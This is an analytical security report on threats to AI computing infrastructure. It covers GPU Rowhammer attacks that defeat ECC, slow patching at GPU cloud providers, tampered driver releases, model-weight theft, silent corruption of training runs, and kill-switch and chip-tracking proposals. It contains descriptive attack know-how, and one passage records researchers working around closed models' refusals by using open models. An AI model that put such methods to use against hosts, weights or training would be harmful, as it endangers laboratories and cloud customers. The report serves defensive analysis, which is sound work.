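In *GDDRHammer*, a second team, Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested 25 NVIDIA cards from two generations and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, so the first A6000 was not an exception. They too gained access to all of the host's memory from the GPU.

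### Why error correction stopped helping

All three attacks assumed that the card's error correction, or ECC, was off. The Toronto team had told NVIDIA about the first attack in January 2025, and NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on in a notice published that July. ECC can slow an A6000 by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, so some owners leave it off. While working on GPUBreach, the researchers found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

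On these cards ECC appears to store eight extra bits for every 16 bytes of data. With them the hardware can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like one, in which case the hardware "repairs" a fourth bit that was correct and reports success. An attacker therefore needs at least two flips in the same block. If N flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

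N² / 2B

Four banks of an A6000 contain about 34 million blocks. For the eight flips of 2025, the formula gives roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a double flip, so NVIDIA's advice was sound at the time. But the expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so a thousand times as many flips produce a million times as many double flips.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to get that many. GDDR6 has a built-in defense that detects rows being opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers evade it by opening decoy rows as well, and earlier attacks on GPUs had opened each decoy about as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor favours the damaging rows, opening them up to 6.6 times as often. On the A6000 this produced about 57,000 flips in four banks. For that many flips, the formula predicts 49 double flips,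 and the researchers counted 53. On a more vulnerable card, the A5000, it predicts about 266, and they counted 306, along with two triple flips.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy, ECC off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Controlled the host, ECC off |
| GDDRHammer | Nearly all RTX A6000s tested | 758 | Read and changed all host memory, ECC off |
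| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Controlled the host, ECC on (A6000 only) |

The rates come from GPUThor's comparison. Hu and colleagues report a best rate of around 2,000, which is higher than the comparison's figure for them but still far below GPUThor's.

The GPUThor researchers could test only the A6000 they owned with ECC on, because the company that rented them the other three cards did not let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) is therefore wrong to report a takeover with ECC on for all four cards. In four banks of the A6000, the researchers produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct and one that it silently "repaired" into a wrong value.

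The detected errors are enough to disrupt a shared service, because each one stops every job on the GPU until somebody resets it. The attack caused one about every 1.02 hours. If a reset takes r hours and errors arrive after t hours of running, the fraction of time lost is

r / (t + r)

Lin and colleagues take their value for r, 0.3 hours, from a study of cloud GPUs. At that value, the card is out of service 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day.

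Taking control of the host was harder. The silent error allowed it even with the IOMMU on, but the detected errors allowed it only with the IOMMU off, because the attacker had about 10 milliseconds to use the corrupted data before the GPU stopped. The researchers took four days to find suitable bits on the card, and the attack then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, GPUThor reduced the whole process on an A6000 from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

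Lin and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. OSG (2026), an American network of shared research computers, told its members that NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for bursts of memory errors, reviewing how users share GPUs, and preferring data-centre products where security matters more. OSG also warns that a driver update does not fully solve the problem. Owners of the affected cards can reduce the risk but not remove it, because a complete solution would need stronger error correction or better defenses in the memory itself. According to The Next Web, the researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November.

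### GDDR6 and HBM

None of these researchers reported a flip in HBM, the stacked memory that NVIDIA puts beside the processor in the A100, the H100 and its other main training chips. All of GPUThor's flips came from four GDDR6 workstation cards of one generation. The same patterns produced no flips on several newer GDDR6 cards, including the L4 and L40, or on the A30, a data-centre card with HBM.

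The evidence about the chips that train frontier models is limited, however. The Toronto team saw no flips on an A100 in 2025, but it used the much weaker GPUHammer patterns. The team wrote on its project website that the H100 was not affected because its memory corrects single errors internally, but reported no test of one. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA found no flips on cards with HBM2e, the version of HBM before the H100's. But as a footnote in GPUBreach points out, NVIDIA suggested in its 2025 notice that several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, might be susceptible.

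The Next Web also relays a report that the attack could still work on the A100. GPUThor argues that a triple flip could get past the error correction on server chips from the A100 onward, because it is of the same class, but an attacker would first have to produce such a flip there. A determined attacker might eventually do so. So far, the NVIDIA chips that researchers have attacked in this way are workstation cards, which Epoch AI does not include in its count of AI accelerators.

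A list of the hardware at risk would therefore leave out most of the computing capacity that NVIDIA has sold for AI and might include some of AMD's products. AMD's response to the first attack, the advisory *GPUHammer* (2025), lists a dozen AMD product lines that use GDDR6 and recommends ECC for them. Nobody has reported bit flips on those cards, but AMD evidently saw the type of memory as the thing to check. Two NVIDIA customers, one with A6000s and the other with H100s, can have quite different exposure to Rowhammer even though they run closely related drivers.

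### Whether AI is turning up more flaws

The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists 326 records from NVIDIA for the 180 days to around mid-2026, or almost two a day. They cover all of NVIDIA's products. Even three driver releases the size of the one in May would account for fewer than 50 of the records, so most must concern other products.

AI models that search code for flaws have found some of these. As of August 2026, NVIDIA's list of acknowledgments credited CVE-2025-33250 to a team from the Chinese company Tencent together with its "automated vulnerability discovery engine", and thanked an AI agent built by Wiz. These few credits are not enough to establish a trend or to attribute the flood of flaws to AI.

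*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts the flaws disclosed each quarter in NVIDIA's driver, CUDA, PyTorch and the container systems Docker and Kubernetes. The researchers had expected a jump once capable AI models began reading the code, but they did not find one. In most of the statistics they examined, they could not reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed. For the Linux kernel, August 2026 was on course to have the most disclosed flaws of any month since its developers began assigning the flaws' identifying numbers themselves, but June had been close to the median.

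They found increases in two places. Organizations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that uses AI to find flaws in important software, disclosed significantly more than a year earlier, compared with similar organizations outside it. Nanos and colleagues warn that members have an incentive to advertise their fixes, and that they themselves had discarded many other tests that showed nothing. This second warning is important. Anyone who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm:

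1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The Glasswing result did hold up when they changed the comparison group in various ways, which makes a pure accident less likely.

The other increase was in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software combined. Nanos and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the two companies are changing this code faster and more people are using it, though programmers using AI could also be introducing new flaws. A count of the flaws found can't show which explanation is right, because it rises both when there are more flaws and when more people look for them.

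Their failure to find a general change is also weak evidence that none occurred. Only a few quarters had passed since the strongest models appeared, and disclosure lags behind discovery when human reviewers have more reports than they can handle. Google's Chrome team, which automated both finding and fixing flaws, has reported a steep rise in the number it fixes. Other projects may see a similar rise once they automate the checking of reports.

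Attackers may gain more from using AI to exploit known flaws quickly than from using it to find new ones. The SemiAnalysis researchers built working demonstrations from public descriptions of old flaws, including one built in an afternoon with an AI agent's help. The best closed models often refused to help, so the researchers wrote most of the code by hand or with open models, which anyone can run.

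A simple model shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a provider installs updates every 30 days, flaws become public at random points in that cycle, and attackers need d days to turn a description into an exploit. The average time for which the provider is open to attack is then

(30 − d)² / 60 days

If an exploit takes one day instead of 20, the average rises from 1.7 days to 14, so the danger grows eightfold even though the number of flaws stays the same.

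### How cloud providers patch

Many providers are slower than that. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 neoclouds, younger cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Only a handful had an automated system for following security bulletins, and the rest largely updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Neoclouds in general may do worse, since the companies tested had agreed to supply a cluster for a published rating.

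CVE-2025-23266, the toolkit flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025, could still be exploited at several of them. The testers escaped from their container and gained administrator rights on the virtual machine underneath. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the outdated toolkit alone did not give them other customers' data. Wiz had advised never relying on containers as the only barrier, and the second barrier evidently helped here.

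One provider had no such barrier. It ran several customers on one shared Kubernetes system with software more than two years out of date. The testers found three possible routes to other customers' passwords and machines, and demonstrated one against a second account they controlled. One real customer on the system sold public access to AI models, so an intruder could have read its users' prompts and altered the answers. The provider took months to fix everything.

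Bigger companies also had lapses. Microsoft's Azure had an up-to-date toolkit in one environment but an NVIDIA driver below the recommended minimum version in another.

Much of what Nanos and colleagues found was unrelated to flaws in NVIDIA's code. One provider had misconfigured the keys that separate customers on its internal network, so the testers could see 532 machines and other endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers. Another provider used a single password-like token that gave access to every customer's monitoring data, including a national intelligence agency's. Birman and Schneider would have classed these as configuration attacks, the kind that uniform systems can help prevent.

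### Shared and dedicated machines

How much these flaws threaten a customer depends on how it rents its machines. The last column of the table follows from how each rental arrangement works and assumes that the provider has set it up correctly.

| Arrangement | Whose code runs on the machine | What an outside attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several customers' containers on one host | Strangers', at the same time | An account, and one flaw in the toolkit or driver |
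| A virtual machine for each customer on one host | Strangers', behind a stronger barrier | An account, and a flaw in the virtual-machine layer |
| Whole machines that pass from customer to customer | Strangers', at earlier times | A change that survives the cleaning between customers |
| A whole cluster for one long-term customer | Only the customer's own | A way into the customer's network or software first |

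Universities, start-ups and companies that rent a few GPUs by the hour are mostly in the first two rows. The largest laboratories are usually in the last. According to Nanos and colleagues, these laboratories rent bare metal, which means physical machines without the provider's virtualization, and generally give the provider no more than read-only access to their systems. Anthropic's agreement to take over the whole of Colossus 1 is an extreme example. An attacker who opens a cloud account cannot be assigned to those machines by chance, which rules out the easiest first step in all these attacks.

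A laboratory that shares its machines with no other organisation can still let in hostile code. Its engineers install software packages and container images that outsiders wrote, and its AI agents write and run programs that nobody has read. An attacker might also steal an employee's password. In each case the intruder starts with the limited rights of one user or one job, but can use a driver flaw to take control of the machine and everyone else's work on it. Prompt updates are therefore worthwhile for such a laboratory too.

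Renting whole machines also leaves a security gap that customers rarely consider. Many GPU servers contain NVIDIA's BlueField network card, which is a small computer with its own processor and operating system. By default, the card trusts the server's administrator. On a rented bare-metal server, that administrator is the customer, who may be able to alter the card's software, and the changes remain after the provider wipes the server's disks for the next customer. SemiAnalysis found this vulnerability on at least one host after checking only a few providers. A laboratory that rents a cluster after another customer therefore needs the provider to restore the software on the network cards as well as on the disks.

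## What a tampered or faulty release could do

If an NVIDIA driver release crashed every machine that ran it, the first customers to install it would suffer most, because the others would hear about it and wait. A release with well-hidden malicious code could reach nearly everyone. Before installing a driver, laboratories mostly check that it came from NVIDIA and that it works, and such a release would pass both checks.

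In a supplier compromise, customers install the attacker's code themselves. Nobody has publicly reported one through NVIDIA's own drivers or firmware. The evidence of what a tampered or faulty release could do comes from attacks and accidents at other software companies, a 2022 theft at NVIDIA and an accidental fault in one of its drivers.

### From the build server to the fleet

Automated machines at NVIDIA compile the source code for each driver release and package it. A user posted a driver log in *RTX Pro 6000 Workstation*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The log lists "dvs-builder" as the account that compiled version 580.105.08 late on 29 October 2025. An attacker who controlled the compilation step could alter every copy of the release.

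After the build, NVIDIA signs the firmware and publishes the packages. Some operators download them from NVIDIA's servers, and others get them from a Linux distributor such as Canonical or Red Hat. Server makers install firmware at the factory and bundle later versions with their own updates. Cloud companies put the driver into images, the disk templates used to start new machines.

| Stage | What would spread a bad release | What would stop or slow it |
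|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's build and signing | Every later copy comes from here | Comparing the output of separate build systems |
| Package servers | Machines that install the newest version automatically | Pinned versions, or a private copy of the server that the laboratory controls |
| Server makers | Factory installation on new machines | The maker's own tests, which delay the release |
| Cloud images | New machines that start from the latest image | Images fixed at a known version |
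| The laboratory's test machines | Faults that appear only later or only at scale | Long tests with realistic jobs |
| The laboratory's fleet | Updating every machine on the same night | Staged rollout and blocked outbound traffic |

Pinning keeps a machine on one named version until an engineer changes the setting. Without it, an update can arrive unannounced. On Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, automatic security updates sometimes replace the driver's libraries while the old driver is still running, and new GPU programs then fail until someone restarts the machine. But a laboratory that holds back every release for a month also leaves known flaws unpatched for that month. Similarly, if a fixed image contains a bad driver, new machines built from it still get that driver after NVIDIA has withdrawn the release.

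In a staged rollout, a laboratory updates a few machines, watches them, and then moves on to larger groups. How much this reveals depends on how often the fault appears. If a fault strikes at random, at an average rate of λ per machine per day, the chance of seeing it at least once on m machines in t days is

P(seen) = 1 − e^(−λmt)

If a fault strikes each machine once in 1,000 days on average, a week of testing on 20 machines has a 13% chance of revealing it, while three days on 1,000 machines has a 95% chance. The later stages of a rollout are therefore also tests, and a laboratory that rushes through them loses most of the benefit.

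The formula doesn't apply to malicious code, which can stay idle until it has been on a machine for a month or until a job starts that is large enough to be a real training run. Blocking outbound traffic is more useful against such code because it limits what the code can do even if nobody has detected it.

### What signatures and attestation prove

A digital signature proves that someone with NVIDIA's key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not protect against changes made before signing. Attackers used this gap at SolarWinds, whose program Orion monitors computer networks. They placed a tool on the company's build system that swapped in altered code while Orion was compiling, and SolarWinds then signed the result. SolarWinds found, according to SecurityWeek, that the attackers never modified its source code repository, so reviewing every line there would not have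 revealed the altered code.

Attestation has the same limit. The customer's checking program sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU replies with a report that contains this number and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware it is running. The GPU signs the report with a key unique to the chip, which NVIDIA has certified. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The checking program then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and accepts the GPU if the signature is valid and

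h(F) = r

where F is the firmware, h is the hash function and r is the reference value. If an attacker tampers with the firmware before NVIDIA calculates r, NVIDIA will publish the hash of the tampered version, and every infected GPU will pass. An attacker who corrupts only the list of reference values gets less, because the chip will still refuse to start firmware without NVIDIA's signature. Attestation is useful against a dishonest cloud provider or a previous tenant who installs different firmware after the release.

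Customers can avoid part of the problem by compiling the driver's open kernel modules themselves from NVIDIA's published source code. A SolarWinds-style change on NVIDIA's build machines would then not reach those modules, but it could still reach the closed libraries and the GPU's firmware, which customers cannot compile.

Linux doesn't always require a signature for the driver either. In the forum log, the driver loaded despite the message "module verification failed". This is usually harmless, since it happens whenever owners compile a module without registering a key for it. But a machine that allows this would also load a driver that an intruder had altered.

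### The 2022 theft from NVIDIA

In February 2022 an extortion group called LAPSUS$ broke into NVIDIA's internal network. The group claimed to have had administrator access to several systems for about a week and to have copied a terabyte of data, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). It published 20 gigabytes as proof. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, NVIDIA confirmed the theft of employee credentials and proprietary information but did not confirm how much was taken.

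The files included two certificates for signing Windows programs. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but older versions of Windows did not enforce the expiry date when loading drivers. Researchers soon found malware signed with one of them, including a password-stealing tool and a program for remotely controlling a victim's computer.

The certificates gave an attacker much less power than control of a release would. They could make malware look like NVIDIA software, but the attacker still had to get it onto each machine. They were also useless against the Linux servers on which laboratories train models, and for signing GPU firmware.

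The access LAPSUS$ claimed is more worrying than the certificates. The group said it had taken driver source code, firmware and "everything about Falcon", a security processor in NVIDIA's GPUs. This material could help someone look for flaws in the chip's own checks. A more patient group with the same access might have looked for a way into the build system. Nobody has reported that LAPSUS$ altered a release. Its demands, which included that NVIDIA open-source its drivers, suggest it wanted publicity and leverage.

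Jensen Huang's Senate testimony on chip smuggling in December 2026 again drew attention to NVIDIA's internal security. JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026) reports that a senator asked for a forensic examination of devices that a former partner of Huang's, accused of spying for China, had access to. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied ever giving this person confidential information and said the company's chief security officer would now report directly to the chief executive. The accusations concern smuggling and Huang's devices, not the systems that build and sign NVIDIA's software.

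### Stealing a model

The SolarWinds attack is the best precedent for theft through a supplier. Between March and June 2020, the company's servers delivered tampered updates to its Orion software that contained a hidden program, later named SUNBURST. SecurityWeek reported that SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had used the tampered version. The company later estimated in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of those customers.

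The 18,000 was a count of downloads, including those by customers who never installed the update and others who installed it only on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact its operators. On connected machines, SUNBURST waited up to two weeks and then sent a short message that helped the attackers decide whether the victim was worth pursuing. The American government counted nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies as targets. That was slightly more than SolarWinds' own count, but under 1% of the downloads.

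The one-in-180 ratio reflects the SolarWinds attackers' choice of targets, so it can't be used to estimate any particular AI laboratory's risk. Most customers escaped because the attackers weren't interested in them and every extra break-in would have raised the risk of discovery. Someone who tampered with an NVIDIA release to steal AI models would target perhaps a dozen laboratories and ignore everyone else.

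NVIDIA was among the companies that received the tampered update. According to TechTarget, NVIDIA said it had found no evidence of a resulting breach. Whether or not the attackers noticed, they had a program inside the company that writes the driver for most of the world's AI hardware, so the case still shows how one supplier's compromise could lead to another's.

A malicious driver could read a model's weights directly from the machine, so the hard part would be sending them out. A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy it over a connection of B bits per second is

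t = 8 × 10¹² / B

At a gigabit per second, copying the weights takes about two hours and accounts for a small part of a large data centre's traffic. If the laboratory limits outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying them takes more than nine days. A training cluster can work under that limit, or with no outside connection at all. The machines that serve customers hold the same weights but are harder to restrict, because they have to send out answers.

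The laboratory also has to measure the traffic somewhere the malicious code cannot interfere. NVIDIA sells network cards and switches as well as GPUs, so a monitor running on NVIDIA's network equipment might get its software from the same compromised supplier. A firewall from another company would be a better place for the monitor.

Stealing AI models is the most plausible malicious use of a tampered NVIDIA release. Spies have already used tampered updates against other targets, the attackers can stay hidden, and they need to succeed at only one laboratory that has a good model. Defenders would have to rely mainly on outbound traffic to detect the theft. SUNBURST went unnoticed for about nine months after the first tampered updates, until the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

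### Changing the results without stopping the run

A malicious release could also alter the results of a training run without stopping it. A tampered driver could change the arithmetic or the text the model learns from.

In this respect, a release is a much stronger tool than a break-in on one machine. When N GPUs average their corrections to the model's weights, an error e on one of them moves the average by only e/N. In a run with 16,000 GPUs, the attacker would have to make that one error 16,000 times as large as the intended effect, and the laboratory's monitoring might well flag it. Random errors on all the GPUs would largely cancel, leaving an average error of about

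e / √N

or 1/126 of a typical individual error. But if the same release adds the same small error on every GPU, nothing cancels and the average moves by the full e.

The error would still have to be useful to the attacker. Training tolerates a lot of noise, and engineers would probably notice within hours if an error were large enough to ruin a run. A more practical aim would be to make a rival's models slightly worse, so that its engineers blamed their own ideas. Planting a hidden behaviour in the finished model would be harder. The attacker would need to know how the laboratory prepares its data and keep the malicious code working as the laboratory changed its software, probably without ever seeing the result.

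Checks for silent alteration have to include a system that doesn't run the suspect release. If a laboratory repeats a calculation on two machines with the same tampered driver, both will give the same wrong answer. Repeating it with an older driver or on another company's chip would expose a large error. Small errors are harder to identify because legitimate updates also change the rounding.

Engineers who found a wrong result would probably also suspect the hardware first, and replace the GPU before questioning the driver. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B and attributed six of them to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. If many replacement GPUs showed the same error, that would point to the software.

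Silent sabotage has a precedent outside AI. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while showing the operators normal readings. Its creators knew the plant's equipment in detail. An attacker would need similar knowledge of a laboratory's training program, so this is the least plausible of the three harms, but it would be the hardest to detect.

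### Stopping the machines

A stoppage is the harm that takes the least skill to cause, and it can happen without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Falcon program, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed the operating system. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Technicians had to repair many by hand, because a computer that crashes as it starts cannot download a fix.

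Many customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the newest release, but this did not protect them because the setting applied only to the program itself. CrowdStrike sent files like the faulty one to everybody at once because it regarded them as data rather than code. A laboratory that pins its NVIDIA driver should therefore check whether anything else on the machine can change the driver's behaviour.

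NVIDIA's data-centre drivers normally wait for an operator to install them, which makes a bad release spread more slowly. If each site installs a release after a random delay that averages τ, and NVIDIA withdraws the release after a time T, the share of sites it reaches is roughly

share = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

| Average delay before installing | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | Withdrawn after 7 days | Withdrawn after 180 days |
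|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 0.2% | 21% | 99.8% |

A driver that crashed machines on installation would resemble the first result in the second row, or perhaps the second result if the crashes were rare. Slow installation gives much less protection against code that stays hidden for six months. In the model, sites also choose their installation dates independently. But they all hurry to install after an urgent security bulletin, so a bad release presented as an urgent fix would spread far more quickly than a routine one.

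An attacker could make a stoppage last much longer by damaging firmware. In February 2022, attackers got into a management network of the satellite company Viasat and overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Whether a malicious release could disable a GPU this thoroughly depends on the recovery methods built into the board. If it could, a laboratory might wait months for new chips.

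### The 66-day hang

Users of NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, have already encountered a driver fault that could stop a whole cluster. They reported that their machines began to fail after running continuously for 66 days and 12 hours. NVIDIA's status tool stopped responding and jobs timed out. Just before the hang, the driver logged errors on NVLink, the connection between the GPUs in a machine. Restarting the machines got them working again.

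The timing of the fault depended on when each machine had last been restarted, so two laboratories that had started their clusters in different weeks would have trouble in different weeks. But operators often restart all the machines in a cluster together, and those machines would then hang at about the same time.

Restarting machines on different days would avoid that, but it would be worse for a large training job. If the restarts of N machines are spread evenly over the cycle, one machine hangs every

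66.5 / N days

or about every 16 hours for 100 machines. A job that needs all 100 would stop each time, compared with once in 66.5 days if they had started together. A service that can lose a machine without trouble would prefer the staggered schedule.

If many laboratories restarted their machines in the same week to install an urgent security fix, and the fix did not cure this fault, their clusters would all hang in the same week about two months later. Nobody has reported this happening. Operators who restart their machines every month for updates would never see the fault. A laboratory that tested a new driver for two weeks and then ran it everywhere without restarts would find nothing wrong in the tests, but the fault would later affect its whole fleet. The hang is a worrying model of a time-triggered attack because it got past ordinary testing without anyone trying to hide it.

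### The argument over kill switches

In all these cases, the supplier was careless or itself a victim. Some governments also worry that NVIDIA could deliberately build a control into its chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies in NVIDIA's chips. It published no technical evidence of either. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a reason to cast doubt on an American one.

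The suspicion had some basis in American politics, since members of Congress were already proposing to make advanced chips trackable. *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that NVIDIA replied by denying China's accusation and urging American policymakers to reject backdoors and kill switches. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that David Reber Jr., the chief security officer who wrote the reply, had worked on cybersecurity for the American government.

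Reber mainly argues that a hard-wired control is a permanent flaw that hostile hackers could find and customers could never remove. NVIDIA compares such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. The company accepts remote wiping on phones because the owner chooses and controls that feature.

The post's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for the authorities to decrypt them. Clipper failed. Its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, was that users could forge the data field that gave the authorities access. The field had only a 16-bit checksum, so a forgery would pass after about 65,000 tries on average. The flaw let users escape the government's control but did not expose their calls to hackers, so it is better evidence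 that built-in controls may not work than that outsiders will take them over.

A closer example is the gaming cards NVIDIA sold in 2021, which detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. NVIDIA announced the limit, so it was not a secret backdoor, but it did restrict how owners could use chips they had bought. NVIDIA then accidentally published a test version of its driver that removed the limit from one model. The next year, LAPSUS$ offered a tool that supposedly bypassed it on others. NVIDIA can evidently restrict a chip's use through its software, but it has had trouble keeping such a restriction in place.

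Nobody outside NVIDIA can fully confirm its denial of a secret kill switch while the GPU's firmware is closed. But such a switch would not be worth the risk to NVIDIA, because its discovery could cost the company most of its foreign sales. NVIDIA also has little need for one, because it could stop a GPU with an ordinary signed firmware update if the customer installed it.

Some researchers have proposed enforcing export rules with chips that need a renewed licence every few months. Customers could not protect themselves by refusing an update or by disconnecting a cluster to block a shutdown command, because the chip would stop if the renewal did not arrive. A fault in the licensing system could therefore stop many laboratories within days of one another, which makes this design riskier than a switch that does nothing until someone uses it.

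### Location checks

The main American proposal in late 2026, the Chip Security Act, was narrower than a kill switch. Introduced in Congress in May 2025, it would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to stop smuggling to China. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As drafted, the act allowed for inspections of data centres, declarations by companies, or location signals from the chips.

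Signals from the chip are the strictest option. In one version of the idea, a trusted server sends a random number to the GPU, which signs it with its own key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds to return must come from within

200t / 2 = 100t kilometres

of the server. A ten-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. That is precise enough to distinguish Texas from China, but not to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

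The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions. Both claims could be true if the method is simple but awkward to apply to millions of chips in other companies' buildings.

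By then NVIDIA had its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says that the company announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their GPUs across several sites, and would not say at the time whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool then covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025.

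Fleet Intelligence can show where a GPU is, but that does not let anyone turn it off, so it is not a kill switch. NVIDIA had argued against hardware controls partly by contrasting them with optional software that the user controls, but the software is no longer optional for these neoclouds. Three days later, Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone, a position compatible with a legal requirement that applies to more customers.

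The security of such a tool depends more on its details than on its purpose. If it could update itself without the operator's approval, it would give NVIDIA, or anyone who had hacked NVIDIA, the kind of direct channel that CrowdStrike used. It also has to send messages out of the data center, which conflicts with the best defense against theft. A laboratory could reduce the conflict by allowing only short, fixed-length messages to a single address. At 300 bytes an hour, a thief who took over that channel would need about 380,000 years to send out a terabyte.

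## Whether a mix of chips would reduce the risk

The protection a mix of chips offers depends on how the laboratories divide the chips among themselves. If each laboratory uses a different chip, a flaw in one hardware and software stack can halt work or expose models at only one company. No single flaw can shut down all of a laboratory's capacity if every laboratory uses several chips, but a thief can then use a flaw in any of the stacks to reach every laboratory's models. Anthropic, which has the most varied fleet of the large laboratories, spreads its work over four kinds of chip, mainly for reasons of supply and price.

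### Three ways to distribute the chips

Suppose there are five laboratories of equal size and five unrelated stacks. Each stack has a 2% yearly risk, as in the earlier calculation, of a flaw that somebody exploits on every machine that runs it. In the first two rows of the table, the flaw stops the machines, and in the last two, it lets a thief copy the models on them.

| Outcome in one year | All five on NVIDIA | Each on a different chip | Each spread evenly over five chips |
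|---|---|---|---|
| A particular laboratory loses all its capacity | 2% | 2% | about 3 in a billion |
| At least one laboratory loses all its capacity | 2% | 9.6% | about 3 in a billion |
| A particular laboratory's models are exposed | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Every laboratory's models are exposed | 2% | about 3 in a billion | 9.6% |

The average laboratory loses 2% of its capacity a year in all three arrangements. Real stacks share some weaknesses, so their figures would be far higher than 3 in a billion, but the ranking would stay the same.

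Giving each laboratory a different chip is the best way to stop a thief from collecting everybody's models, and no laboratory has to port its software to a second chip. But each laboratory gains little, because its own risk is 2% whether or not its rivals use the same chip. Most of the benefit goes to customers and governments that want at least one laboratory to keep working. If attackers concentrate on the most common chip, however, a laboratory that switches away from it also becomes safer.

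A laboratory that spreads its work over several chips does gain something for itself, namely protection against a total stoppage, but it pays with a greater risk of theft. The 9.6% assumes that it puts its best model on all five stacks. If it uses only k of them for that model, the risk of exposure is

1 − 0.98ᵏ

or 2% for one stack, 4% for two and 7.8% for four. A laboratory could therefore keep an unreleased model on one kind of chip and serve older models on the others. The drawback is that no other cluster can then take over if that one stops. A compromise is to store an encrypted copy beside the backup cluster and keep the key elsewhere until an emergency. The backup stack would then expose the model only while it was in use.

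### What Anthropic's variety buys

Anthropic said in its October 2026 prospectus that using several kinds of chip gives it more computing capacity, makes it less dependent on any one supplier and lets it send each task to suitable hardware, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026). Analysts quoted in the article also cited bargaining power and protection against swings in NVIDIA's supply. None of them mentioned flaws in NVIDIA's software. Any security benefit is probably a by-product, and Anthropic may not have arranged its chips to maximize it.

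A rough calculation shows how much of the fleet would survive if every NVIDIA GPU had to stop. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 gave Anthropic 1.19 million H100-equivalents, of which about 0.65 million were not Trainium. Colossus 1, which Anthropic has since rented, adds 0.28 million, all NVIDIA's. If the rest of the chips that weren't Trainium were TPUs, a halt would have cost Anthropic

0.28 / 1.47 = 19%

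of this capacity. If they were all NVIDIA GPUs, it would have cost 63%. The calculation leaves out everything else that Anthropic has installed in 2026, so it is only a guide to the scale of the loss.

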